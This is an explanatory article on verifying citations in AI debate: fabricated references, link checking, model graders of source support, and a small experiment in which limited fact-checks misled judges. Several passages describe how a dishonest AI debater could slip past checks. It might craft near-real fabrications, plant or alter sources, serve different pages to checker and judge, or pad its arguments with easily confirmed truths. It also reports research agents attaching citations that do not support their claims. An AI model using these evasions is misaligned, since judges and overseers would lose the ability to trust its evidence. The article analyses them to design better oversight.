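If 2% of citations were fabricated, then at the rates Kim and colleagues measured, about 16% of the citations flagged by Gemini 2.5 Pro would actually be fabricated, compared with less than 3% of those flagged by DeepSeek-V3.2. Gemini's flags would be more trustworthy even though it misses half the fabrications, because DeepSeek catches 91% of them but also flags most real references.

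Debaters could fall in either column. Models without search often invent references, so a judge should take a flag against one seriously. Debaters with search seem to invent few sources, so a judge that treated every flag as proof would often punish an honest debater. In both cases, a pass is more reliable than a flag. With this checker, about 0.1% of unflagged citations would be fabricated in the first column and about 2% in the second.

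A second check on the flagged citations helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's. If 2% of citations are fabricated and both checks have the same error rates, about 95% of citations flagged twice would be fabricated. But two programs that search the same databases will both fail to find the same real but obscure thesis, so the second check needs to use a different source of evidence or be done by a person.

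The machine learning conference ICLR had people check the references that its software flagged. For the 2026 meeting, the software extracted the references from 19,525 submissions and looked them up in several databases and on the web. The organisers report that it had "a significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to foreign-language papers whose titles the authors had translated into English. Senior reviewers therefore examined the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked all of them again. At least three people reviewed each flagged paper. The conference rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, 647 of them according to Li and colleagues, but allowed appeals.

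ACL, a conference on language processing, also had experts confirm what its software flagged. It found citations to works that do not exist in more than 100 papers it had accepted for 2026. Both conferences could do this because they had a large organisation and weeks to decide. In a debate, a flag could instead prompt a closer check of that one citation before the judge reaches a verdict.

### Links that work but lead nowhere

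Debaters with web search often cite pages that no scholarly database lists. A program can check a link by requesting the page and reading the status code the server sends back. A code of 200 means success, and 404 means the page was not found.

The HTTP status code is often misleading. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched thousands of web pages with a simple program. About a fifth of the pages that returned a 200 didn't contain the main content. Some were tests to keep out bots, some were error messages, and others were empty frames that fill with text only in a full browser. Zhang also requested random addresses that didn't exist, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200. On those sites, an invented link would pass a check of the status code alone.

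Systems also commonly mistake existing pages for missing ones. In Zhang's sample, servers refused the program's request for 25.7% of the 4,795 cited pages, often with a code that means "forbidden". A refusal doesn't show that the page is missing, since a person with a browser may be able to open it.

Simple rules can find most of the unusable responses. Zhang's best combination flagged a response if it had fewer than 930 characters of text, if the site redirected the request to its home page, or if the page resembled what the site returned for a made-up address. These rules caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. Loading a page in a full browser recovers some missing content, but the median load took 19.7 seconds, against 1.6 for a simple request. A checker can save time by using the browser only for pages that the rules flag.

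Debaters could also check their own links before presenting them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* tested this by giving three models a link checker and letting them revise their answers. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the checker but kept proposing links that the checker had flagged.

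Running the link checker removes careless errors with little effort, but it accepts any page that returns an HTTP 200 status. It also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls, blocked requests and timeouts. The researchers opened 600 of these unclassified links in a full browser and found that 89% were live or belonged to real pages that blocked access.

### Citations written to pass

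Most of these tests use errors that models or authors made without trying to fool a checker. Debate training could produce fabrications that are harder to catch. If training penalises the fabrications a checker catches, it favours the ones the checker misses, and the checker's detection rate falls over time. Suppose 2% of citations are still fabricated but the checker now catches only 20% of them instead of 95%. With the same 3% false positive rate, only about 12% of its flags would be right, and most fabrications would pass.

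A fabricated citation can pass an existence check if it makes only small changes to a real reference. Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications combined details of real publications with invented ones. One cited a real paper called Self-Refine, with the correct arXiv identifier, but gave it invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. A program that only resolved the identifier would have confirmed the citation. Comparing authors flagged only two of the nine. In five cases, searching for the altered title didn't find the real paper, so the program had no authors to compare. Most of these were found only when someone read the entries.

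*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), Ansari's study of the fabricated NeurIPS citations, recommends checking the title, authors, venue, date and identifier together. Its procedure is to search for the work, compare its details, confirm that the identifier leads to the same work, and send suspicious cases to a person. In a debate, the program could also replace the debater's version of a reference with the database record and link to the real paper. A debater would then gain nothing by changing "Longer" to "Shorter" in the title, because the judge would see the original title.

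A lookup will fail to find many real but obscure sources, such as out-of-print books, unpublished theses and reports that exist only on paper. Treating a failed lookup as proof of fabrication would punish honest debaters whose best evidence is obscure, but ignoring it would let debaters invent obscure sources without being caught. A fairer rule would give the citation no weight until the debater provides a text that others can check, without penalising the debater for the failed lookup.

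A source can also be a fake planted for others to find. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine, the team published two blog posts about it and two research reports on a preprint server. Within weeks, Futurism reports, chatbots were describing the condition as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the reports. The server has since removed the reports, but until then they would have passed an existence check.

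A fabricated reference can become easier to find as people repeat it. Zhao and colleagues counted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even without a record of the work itself. This was sensible for old or poorly indexed publications, but they also found a growing number of entries that match no real publication and appear in Google Scholar only because papers cite them. A checker for debates should therefore require the work itself or a record from its publisher, because the citations may all repeat the same fabricated reference.

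Web pages can also change after the check. Zhang examined links to pages that, in 2023, had contained a passage supporting a claim. By October 2026, 5.8% of the pages that still had usable content no longer supported the claim. The figure would have been 21.9% if Zhang had counted every page that returned an HTTP 200 status as usable. These were presumably ordinary edits, but someone who controls a page could add or remove a sentence between the check and the verdict. The server could also send one version to the checker and another to the judge, since many sites already respond differently to programs and browsers.

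### Archived copies and supplied texts

The best protection against changing pages is to save a copy. When a debater cites a page, the protocol can download it and record the time, so the judge, the opponent and any later checker can all read the same copy. A failed download would show up while the debater can still offer another source. Checking for an older copy in an independent archive gives further protection, because a page the debater published during the debate wouldn't have one. This check wouldn't have helped with bixonimania, whose documents were online long enough for others to archive them.

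The protocol can require debaters to supply the text of paywalled papers and offline sources. In the nurse debate, the debater would hand over the whole sleep study, or at least the pages with the relevant results and enough information to identify them. A program could then run quote matching, and the opponent could look for passages that the debater left out. Copyright or privacy rules may prevent a debater from sharing some texts, so the protocol would need to allow restricted access or accept that certain sources are unusable.

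When a debater supplies the text of a cited source, the program should check that text too, because a language model that can invent a reference can also write the paper it refers to. The program can compare the text with the publisher's abstract or a library copy. If no independent copy exists, the judge knows only that the debater produced a document, and should give it little more weight than the debater's own word.

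## How can a system check that a source supports the claim?

Once a system has a copy of the cited source, it can use a language model to compare the source with the claim. In some tests, language models agree with people about as often as people agree with each other, but they are less reliable when a source supports only part of a claim. Even a perfect check would pass an accurate citation of a bad study, or of a good study that several others contradict.

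### What counts as support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a widely used definition of support, called "attributable to identified sources". A source P supports a sentence s if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s". The reader judges only whether the source backs the sentence, not whether the sentence is true.

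The full definition has four conditions:

1. The system names the specific parts of the source that it relies on.
2. A reader can understand the sentence in its context.
3. The sentence makes a complete statement once someone rewrites it to stand alone.
4. The reader would agree that the statement holds according to those parts of the source.

The rewriting is necessary because many sentences depend on the ones before them. Nobody can check "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" is and when he was that age. In Rashkin and colleagues' example, the sentence means that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The date of the claim matters too, since "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" was false in 2010 and true in 2021.

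A source can support a claim without containing the same words. An encyclopedia entry that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release date as November 1968 supports the claim that he was 25 when it came out, although the reader has to calculate his age from the dates. Checking other claims also requires background knowledge, and readers are more likely to disagree about those because they don't all know the same things.

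Rashkin and colleagues asked five people to judge each example and hid the source at first, because readers who can see it tend to fill the gaps in a vague sentence. A sentence failed if it was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even a small detail. But the annotators could skip any source that required expert knowledge. A debate protocol can't skip such sources, because debate is meant for questions that the judge lacks the expertise to answer. The protocol needs a reader who understands the field, or a model that can stand in for one.

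### The check, step by step

Checkers differ in their details, but a thorough one would work as follows:

1. A program pairs each citation with the sentence it belongs to.
2. A language model splits the sentence into single claims and rewrites each one to stand alone.
3. The program opens the source, or a saved copy of it.
4. The model picks out the passages that bear on the claim, and the program confirms that they appear word for word in the source.
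5. The model compares the passages with the claim and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed".

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* argues for splitting long medical answers into separate claims, because a single verdict on a long answer hides which claims are wrong. The same problem arises when a debater writes that longer rest "cut errors and saved hospitals money" but cites a study that looked only at errors.

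The word-for-word test in step 4 stops the checker from inventing evidence. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used such a test and then checked whether the passages together supported the whole sentence. If either test failed, the model received an explanation of the failure and tried again.

Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an article about a checker called SourceCheckup, includes two examples that show the difference between "contradicted" and "not addressed". GPT-4 claimed that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but the source it cited concluded the opposite. In another answer, GPT-4 recommended a starting dose for one type of defibrillator and cited a source that discussed only a different type. In a debate, a contradiction gives the judge a reason to doubt the claim itself. If the source doesn't address the claim,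 the debater has failed to support it, but the claim may still be true.

A support check can also catch a real source that has nothing to do with the claim. Liu and colleagues, who listed nine kinds of mismatch between citations and sources, found a paper that said organic materials play a role in electronic devices and cited a study of moth pheromones. A fault in the system that resolves DOIs had caused thousands of unrelated papers to cite the moth study, and an existence check would have passed these citations.

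### Four changes to the nurse study

Suppose the sleep study in the nurse debate contains this passage: "In a survey of 412 hospital nurses, those with longer rest between shifts reported 14% fewer errors. The difference may be due to chance." The table shows four ways to misstate the passage, each changing one detail.

| Change | What the debater writes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A different number | Nurses with longer rest reported 40% fewer errors, though this may be due to chance | Contradicted |
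| A missing hedge | Nurses with longer rest reported 14% fewer errors | Partly supported |
| A different population | Doctors with longer rest reported 14% fewer errors, though this may be due to chance | Not addressed |
| A correlation presented as a cause | Longer rest cut nurses' errors by 14%, though this may be due to chance | Not addressed |

The checker can catch the wrong number by comparing the figure in the claim with the one in the source. To catch the wrong population, it has to recognize that a survey of nurses isn't evidence about doctors. The causal claim, that longer rest reduces errors, is harder to catch because it sounds so much like the survey's finding that longer rest went with fewer errors. But well-staffed hospitals might both give nurses longer rest and have fewer errors for other reasons.

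The claim with the missing hedge doesn't fit any of the three verdicts well. Everything the debater wrote matches the study, but the sentence leaves out the context a judge would most want to know. The claim would fail under the instructions Rashkin and colleagues gave. Many checkers have a separate verdict for partial support, which is more informative if the checker also names the missing part.

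A checker also needs to report every fault it finds. If it reported only the wrong number in "longer rest cut errors by 40%", the debater could change 40% to 14% and still present a correlation as a cause.

Human writers make similar changes. Liu and colleagues describe a case in which researchers counted how many focus groups (group interviews) other studies had used. A later paper cited the count as a recommendation to use three groups, although the researchers had recommended no number. When the researchers examined 205 articles that cited their study, they found that 50.7% had presented its description as advice.

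Liu and colleagues also tested eight models on recognising such faults. Each model received a citing sentence and the relevant passage, and chose one of the nine error types or "correct". The table gives the range of F1 scores across the models when they reasoned before answering. An F1 score (1 is perfect) combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with the share of true cases it finds.

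| Type of citation | F1 score |
|---|---|
| The passage doesn't support the claim at all | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Correct | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Wrong number | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Wrong name, place or other specific detail | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| Finding stretched too far | 0.28 to 0.53 |
| Only part of the claim has support | 0.19 to 0.43 |

A model with a low score may have noticed an error and chosen the wrong label, rather than accepted the citation. But while reasoning, the models tended to correct a wrong detail before they judged the citation, so they could miss an error such as a change from "nurses" to "doctors".

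Liu and colleagues report that the models were much better at simply telling correct citations from incorrect ones, with an average score of about 0.95. This figure is hard to reconcile with the table. It should be the average of the scores for correct and incorrect citations, but the table gives at most 0.86 for correct ones, so the average couldn't exceed 0.93 even with a perfect score for incorrect ones.

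The test was also easier than a real check, because the models didn't have to find the passage and the researchers had introduced most of the errors deliberately. According to *RefVerifier* (2026), other test sets have similar weaknesses: some include only abstracts, and another relies on artificial distortions.

### Working links, unsupported claims

Research agents, which search the web and write reports with citations, do much the same work as a debater with search. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role, using 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. A program extracted the links from each report along with the sentences they belonged to. Each citation then went through three tests of increasing difficulty:

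1. Does the link open a page with readable content?
2. Is the page about the same topic as the claim?
3. Does the page support the specific facts, numbers and dates in the claim?

A program ran the link test, and a language model graded the other two. The first column of figures below is the share of questions for which the model produced a report with valid citations.

| Model | Reports with valid citations | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
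|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100% | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 100% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
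| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100% | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked, but the share of supported claims ranged from 24% to 77%. In the clearest example, GPT-5.4, all of the links worked and 94% of the pages were on topic, but fewer than half of the claims were supported. A judge who clicked one of these links and skimmed the page would probably feel reassured.

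These models now have successors that may do better, although in the table Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than Claude Opus 4.5. The figures for the weakest models may rest on very few reports. Every percentage in the first column is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered only 30 of the 130 questions. If so, Pixtral Large's results come from five reports.

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. A tool call is a single action such as running a search or opening a page.

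| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

GPT-5.4 lost 62 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 22, while at least 92% of the links still worked and led to pages on the right topic. More than half of GPT-5.4's drop came between 2 and 10 calls. Onweller and colleagues attribute this to information overload, where a model that has more sources to combine is more likely to cite the wrong source for a fact.

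That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. A model with more material may also write longer reports with more specific claims, which are harder to support. *Cited but Not Verified* gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller differences between rows may be due to chance.

Reading more of each source may help more than finding additional sources. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how much of each paper a small model could see while it wrote. When the limit rose from 400 to 1,500 characters per paper, the share of supported claims rose from 45% to 58%. The test involved only one small model, so results may differ for larger ones. Still, a debater that keeps adding sources to outdo its opponent could end up with more citations, each of them weaker.

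### How much of the shortfall comes from the grader?

A claim could fail the support test in *Cited but Not Verified* because the page contradicted it, the page didn't mention it, or the grader was unsure. A support rate of 48% therefore doesn't mean that the other 52% of claims were false, or even that their sources contradicted them.

The program may also have matched some claims with the wrong source. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every uncited sentence before it. Writers often cite this way, but some of those sentences may have been the model's own comments.

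In the topic test, the grader saw at most 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. The researchers don't mention this limit for the support test. If they also applied it there, the grader would have failed claims whose evidence appeared later on the page. In a scientific paper, 5,000 characters may not reach beyond the introduction.

Onweller and colleagues reviewed 50 to 100 of the grader's decisions by hand and adjusted it accordingly, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, suggests that such graders are too strict. The researchers took a report on 25 topics and altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways. One altered claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum, while the cited textbook defined it as an infinite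 one. Six models labelled all 624 pairs of claims and sources, and a person reviewed the labels and settled the disagreements.

Eight models then graded the same pairs. They rejected about 86% of the claims with the subtlest changes and nearly all of those with a reversed meaning. But they also rejected between 18% (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47% (gpt-oss-120b) of the claims that the sources did support. The more expensive models were not clearly better.

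If a grader's error rates are known, a researcher can correct for them. Let r be the share of supported claims that the grader rejects and a the share of unsupported claims that it accepts. Then:

observed support = true support × (1 − r) + (1 − true support) × a

true support = (observed support − a) / (1 − r − a)

Suppose the grader in *Cited but Not Verified* rejected 20% of supported claims and accepted 5% of unsupported ones. Correcting for these errors would raise GPT-5.4's support rate from 48% to about 57%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 77% to about 96%. If the error rates were the same for every model, the grader couldn't have rejected much more than 20% of supported claims. At 30%, it would have passed only 70% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims even if all of them were supported, but it passed 77%. The ranking would stay the same after the correction, but the best model's citations might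 be much better than they appear.

These error rates are only illustrative. The test by Leung and colleagues was unusually harsh because only 18.4% of the pairs counted as supported, although about 40% of the claims were unaltered. Two of the eight graders had also helped produce the labels. For a debate, the rejections matter more than the averages because each one could make the judge lose trust in an honest debater.

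### Other research systems and human writers

Hirsch and colleagues examined three open-source research systems in which several AI agents pass information to one another. They measured citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that had one and were supported by the cited sources. Across 20 research questions, it was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Onweller and colleagues, because Hirsch and colleagues also counted missing citations as failures.

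The researchers traced each error to the agent that introduced it. In AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were claims that the agent's own material didn't support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, more often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

Errors were rare when an AI-Q agent extracted text from a single document (3.8%) but common in notes that combined several documents (70.8%). Giving AI-Q's main agent the extracts instead of the notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% in a larger test, although the uncertainty was almost as large as the improvement. A debate protocol could similarly require debaters to cite the source's own text instead of a summary.

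The earlier SourceCheckup study used a looser standard, counting a statement as supported if any source in the same answer supported it. Still, 30% of the statements from GPT-4 with web search were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. These results date from early 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest.

Human experts make such errors too. In their review of medical papers, Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of the claims attributed to a source misreport it. About half of these are major errors (8.0% of all attributed claims), in which the source doesn't support the claim at all. The others are mostly minor, such as a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The rates vary widely between studies.

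They found no improvement over time. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) gave a higher estimate of 25.4%, but the difference is mainly due to a change of method. The new method allows for papers that quote the same source several times. When they applied it to the older studies, the estimate fell to 17.0%.

Most of the models in *Cited but Not Verified* therefore seem to cite less accurately than medical researchers do. Whether the best model does too depends on how strict the grader was. The human error rate also matters when designing penalties. If a debater lost whenever a checker found one unsupported claim, a careful expert who made ten cited claims would lose most of the time. At an error rate of 16.9%, the chance of at least one error in ten claims is 1 − 0.831¹⁰, or about 84%, assuming that the errors are independent. A protocol could reduce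 this problem by penalising major errors and asking the debater to correct minor ones.

### Do model graders agree with people?

Researchers usually test a grader by having people judge the same citations. Simple agreement can be misleading, since two graders who each approve 80% of citations at random would agree 68% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

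A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Several tests compare models with people. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) covers clinical claims with verbatim quotations, *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) covers Chinese legal reports, *Verified Misguidance* (2026) covers citation failures in models with search, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) covers long research reports.

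| Test | Agreement between model and people | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | 89% and 91% with two annotators (κ = 0.81 and 0.86) | 91% (κ = 0.85) |
| *LegalCiteTrust* | κ = 0.82 | Not given |
| *Verified Misguidance* | κ = 0.79 to 0.88 | 0.81 or higher on a similar measure |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 76% (κ = 0.62) | κ = 0.71 |
| *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* | 69% on full support, 75% on single citations | Not given |

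Several of the models match or exceed the average kappa of 0.73 between human raters in the medical studies that Baethge and Jergas reviewed. SourceCheckup's grader, a version of GPT-4, agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

The tests differ too much for a strict ranking. Agreement was high in *Verifiable by Construction*, where the grader compared a claim with one short quotation. It was lower for Hirsch and colleagues, whose grader searched through everything an agent had read. Unclear claims also reduced agreement. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, agreement on single citations rose from 75% to 81% when the researchers left out one system whose claims had confused the experts.

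Graders can also be too lenient or too strict. In that study, 85% of the disagreements were cases where the model accepted a claim as fully supported and the researchers didn't. The graders that Leung and colleagues tested were mostly too strict. A designer can't tell whether a grader is lenient or strict without testing it on citations from actual debates.

When a model and a person disagree, the person is sometimes wrong. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) found that most disagreements concerned partial support. Another person independently reassessed the disputed cases and agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first human judge. Some of the human errors came from careless reading.

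A grader can be accurate on average and still be unreliable on a particular citation. Chaganti had two automatic graders check the same 9,226 claims. They approved 51% and 52% of the claims but disagreed on one in four. Such errors may largely cancel out when comparing models, but a debate may depend on a single citation. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) also treats any single checker's verdict as uncertain.

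A protocol should give the judge the source passage as well as the grader's verdict. A judge who reads "may be due to chance" next to the debater's claim can see that the debater left out the hedge, without having to trust the grader. If the passage is too technical for the judge, a second model can grade it independently, and a person can look at the cases where the two models disagree. Either debater could also dispute a verdict by pointing to another passage in the same source.

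### A source can support a false claim

A claim that passes the check is only as reliable as its source. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left the quality of sources out of their definition. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the reader's purpose. The last depends on the study's design, its age, the people it covered and the standing of the institution behind it.

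The planted reports about bixonimania, the invented skin condition, would have supported false claims about its symptoms. In the nurse debate, the study might be real and the debater's summary accurate, but the study surveys nurses about their own errors, so it could still give the wrong answer if tired nurses notice fewer of them.

A system can automatically check some aspects of a paper's quality, such as its age and whether the journal has retracted it. Whether a survey of 412 nurses is good enough is a matter of judgement. A single quality score would hide that judgement from the judge, so it is probably better to show the judge the study's size and design and let the debaters argue about them.

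The check also covers only the cited document. A debater might cite a review article that misreports an earlier trial, and the claim would pass because the review supports it. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 5.3% of quotations in medical papers cite a source that is itself quoting another, and these indirect quotations have high error rates. A careful checker would follow the reference back to the original trial.

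### Selective citation and the opponent

Selective citation passes even a perfect support check, because the claim and the cited paper are the same whether or not other studies disagree.

Chaganti's experiment shows this. The small model wrote research summaries using either papers it had found by searching or papers that experts had cited on the same topic. With 1,500 characters of each paper visible, 58% of its claims had support in both conditions. The support score did not reflect that the summaries based on searching cited only 40% of the papers that the experts had cited, compared with 60% when the model received those papers directly.

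A strict support check can help a little by limiting what a debater may conclude from one source. A single study doesn't support "Research shows that longer rest cuts errors", which is a claim about the whole literature. The debater would have to write "one study found" instead, which might prompt the judge to ask about others.

The opponent is a better remedy because it gains by finding what the debater left out. It doesn't need a complete review of the literature, since one large contrary study may be enough to change the judge's mind. In the nurse debate, it could cite the three larger studies that found no effect, and the system could run the same support check on them. In the fat-controlled diet case, an opponent could have answered the Oslo trial by citing the other three trials.

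This works only if the opponent finds the contrary studies. In Chaganti's experiment, the search found 43% of the relevant papers, although all of them were in the collection. If an opponent had a 43% chance of finding each of three contrary studies, and these chances were independent, it would find at least one about 81% of the time. If there were only one contrary study, it would miss it 57% of the time. Two copies of the same model using the same search tool may also miss the same papers, so it could help to give the debaters different tools. If researchers never published the studies that found no effect, even a perfect search won't find them.

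When the first debater is right, an opponent can also mislead the judge by citing the few weak studies that disagree, which makes a settled question look open. Every citation on both sides could still pass its support check. The judge would then have to weigh the studies, and a judge who only counted them could choose wrongly. The debaters can explain why one study is better than another, but this again depends on their skill and on the judge's ability to follow the argument.

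If a debater introduces a study in the last turn, its opponent has no chance to point out what the study omits or which other studies contradict it. The protocol can prevent this by banning new sources in the final turn or by giving the opponent a short reply.

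## Does it help to give the judge a few checks?

A debate can contain dozens of citations, but the protocol may allow checks on only a few of them. In a small experiment from 2026, judges were wrong more often when they could check one or two statements than when they could check none. This was partly because the checker was faulty and partly because the judges drew the wrong conclusions from accurate checks.

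### Three invented worlds

An independent researcher ran the experiment, which is summarised in a proposal on the fundraising site Manifund. To make sure the judges knew nothing about the subject, the researcher had Claude Opus 4.6 write page-length descriptions of three fictional continents, covering their politics, history and unsolved problems. The researcher also produced 106 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economy of a state called the Ossene Compact compared with its rival. The right answer was "strengthened", because the Compact learned to smelt iron while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue.

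Each debate worked as follows:

1. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read the description and argued for three rounds, one for the right answer and one for the wrong one.
2. A judge read the debate but not the description. The judge was either a third copy of the 70B model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.
3. The judge could put a limited number of questions to an oracle, another copy of the 70B model that had the description. Each question asked whether the text supported a particular assertion.
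4. The oracle was supposed to answer "yes" if the text supported the assertion, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" if the text didn't mention it.
5. The judge picked a winner.

The researcher ran three debates on each question, 318 in total, and had both judges decide every debate with 0, 1, 2 and 5 checks. The 70B judge also decided 39 debates with 20 checks. The 8B judge couldn't, because so many questions exceeded the amount of text it could process. The table shows how often the debater with the wrong answer won, with counts calculated from the percentages.

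| Checks allowed | 70B judge: wrong side won | 8B judge: wrong side won |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% (6 of 318) | 18.6% (59 of 318) |
| 1 | 8.8% (28 of 318) | 21.4% (68 of 318) |
| 2 | 9.4% (30 of 318) | 26.1% (83 of 318) |
| 5 | 5.3% (17 of 318) | 23.0% (73 of 318) |
| 20 | 0.0% (0 of 39) | Not tested |

Each judge got 24 more debates wrong with two checks than with none. Five checks did less harm, but both judges still did worse than when they relied on the arguments alone.

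### How the checks misled the judges

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them, and found two main causes.

With the 70B judge, the oracle rejected a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater in about 60% of these cases. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a body called the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The text said that the Directorate had paid but didn't mention whether anyone had disputed the penalty. The oracle should have answered "not addressed" but answered "no", which gave the judge a reason to distrust a debater whose main point was correct.

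A citation checker can make the same mistake. In the nurse debate, an honest debater might write that a hospital "readily" adopted longer rest, citing a report that says only that the hospital adopted it. If the checker returned "contradicted" because of that one unsupported word, the whole report would look like bad evidence.

The 8B judge had a different problem in about 80% of its cases. It checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle confirmed it, and the judge wrongly concluded that this debater had the better argument. In the blockade debate, the dishonest debater said the rival state had kept control of the mountain passes. If the judge confirmed this, it would still not know which economy had gained more from the blockade.

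A "verified" mark on one citation could make a whole argument look sound. A debater opposing longer rest for nurses might accurately cite a staffing report for the number of nurses at the hospital, then claim without good evidence that longer rest has no effect on errors. If the judge used its only check on the staffing report, the result would be accurate but wouldn't help the judge assess the disputed claim.

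Confirming one statement should change the judge's mind very little, because a debater with the wrong answer can still say many true things. Suppose 95% of a debater's statements are true when it has the right answer and 80% when it has the wrong one. A judge starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the debater has the right answer, then checks one of its statements at random. If the statement is true, that chance rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. If the statement is false, the chance falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%.

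In this example, a "no" is much more informative than a "yes", but only if the oracle is reliable. If it also answered "no" to one in ten true statements, the chance after a "no" would rise from 20% to about 34%. Judges also don't pick statements at random, and a debater that expects a check can fill its argument with true statements that are easy to confirm.

### How strong is the result?

The 318 debates were not independent, because each question came up three times and a confusing question could produce three wrong verdicts. In the worst case, all three debates on a question would end the same way, leaving only 106 independent results. The 70B judge would then have been wrong on about 2 questions without checks and 10 with two checks. A gap that large would still arise by chance less than 5% of the time, so the checks probably did make the 70B judge less accurate in this set-up.

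The evidence on the 8B judge is weaker. On the same assumption, it would have been wrong on about 20 questions without checks and 28 with two checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This matters for citations because most of the evidence that trust spreads from an irrelevant truth comes from the 8B judge.

The faulty oracle also makes the 70B result harder to interpret. If it caused 60% of the new errors with two checks, the wrong side would have won roughly 12 to 16 times with a perfect oracle, compared with 6 times without checks. With so few independent questions, that difference could be due to chance.

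The proposal on Manifund describes the results as a U-shaped accuracy curve, in which a few checks hurt and many help. The evidence that many checks help comes mainly from the 39 debates with 20 checks, which had no errors. Even if the debates were independent, that result would be compatible with a true error rate of about 7%. The 1.9% error rate without checks would also produce less than one error in 39 debates on average, so the experiment can't show that 20 checks are better than none.

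The 70B judge also had little room to improve, since it was right 98.1% of the time without knowing anything about the fictional worlds. This suggests that the wrong side's arguments were often weak. Checks might help more when the debaters lie more convincingly and the judge's accuracy is close to chance. The models are from 2024 and far less capable than current ones, so a newer judge might choose better questions and a newer oracle might follow its instructions more reliably.

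The proposal would test some of this by using a better oracle and stronger models, and having each debater write several arguments and use the most convincing one. According to the proposal, the harm may be an artefact of the original design. In July 2026, the proposal's page showed no money raised.

### Does trust spread to unchecked items?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them chosen at random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Participants who checked the citations reported less trust, but they chose whether to check, so they may have been more doubtful to begin with.

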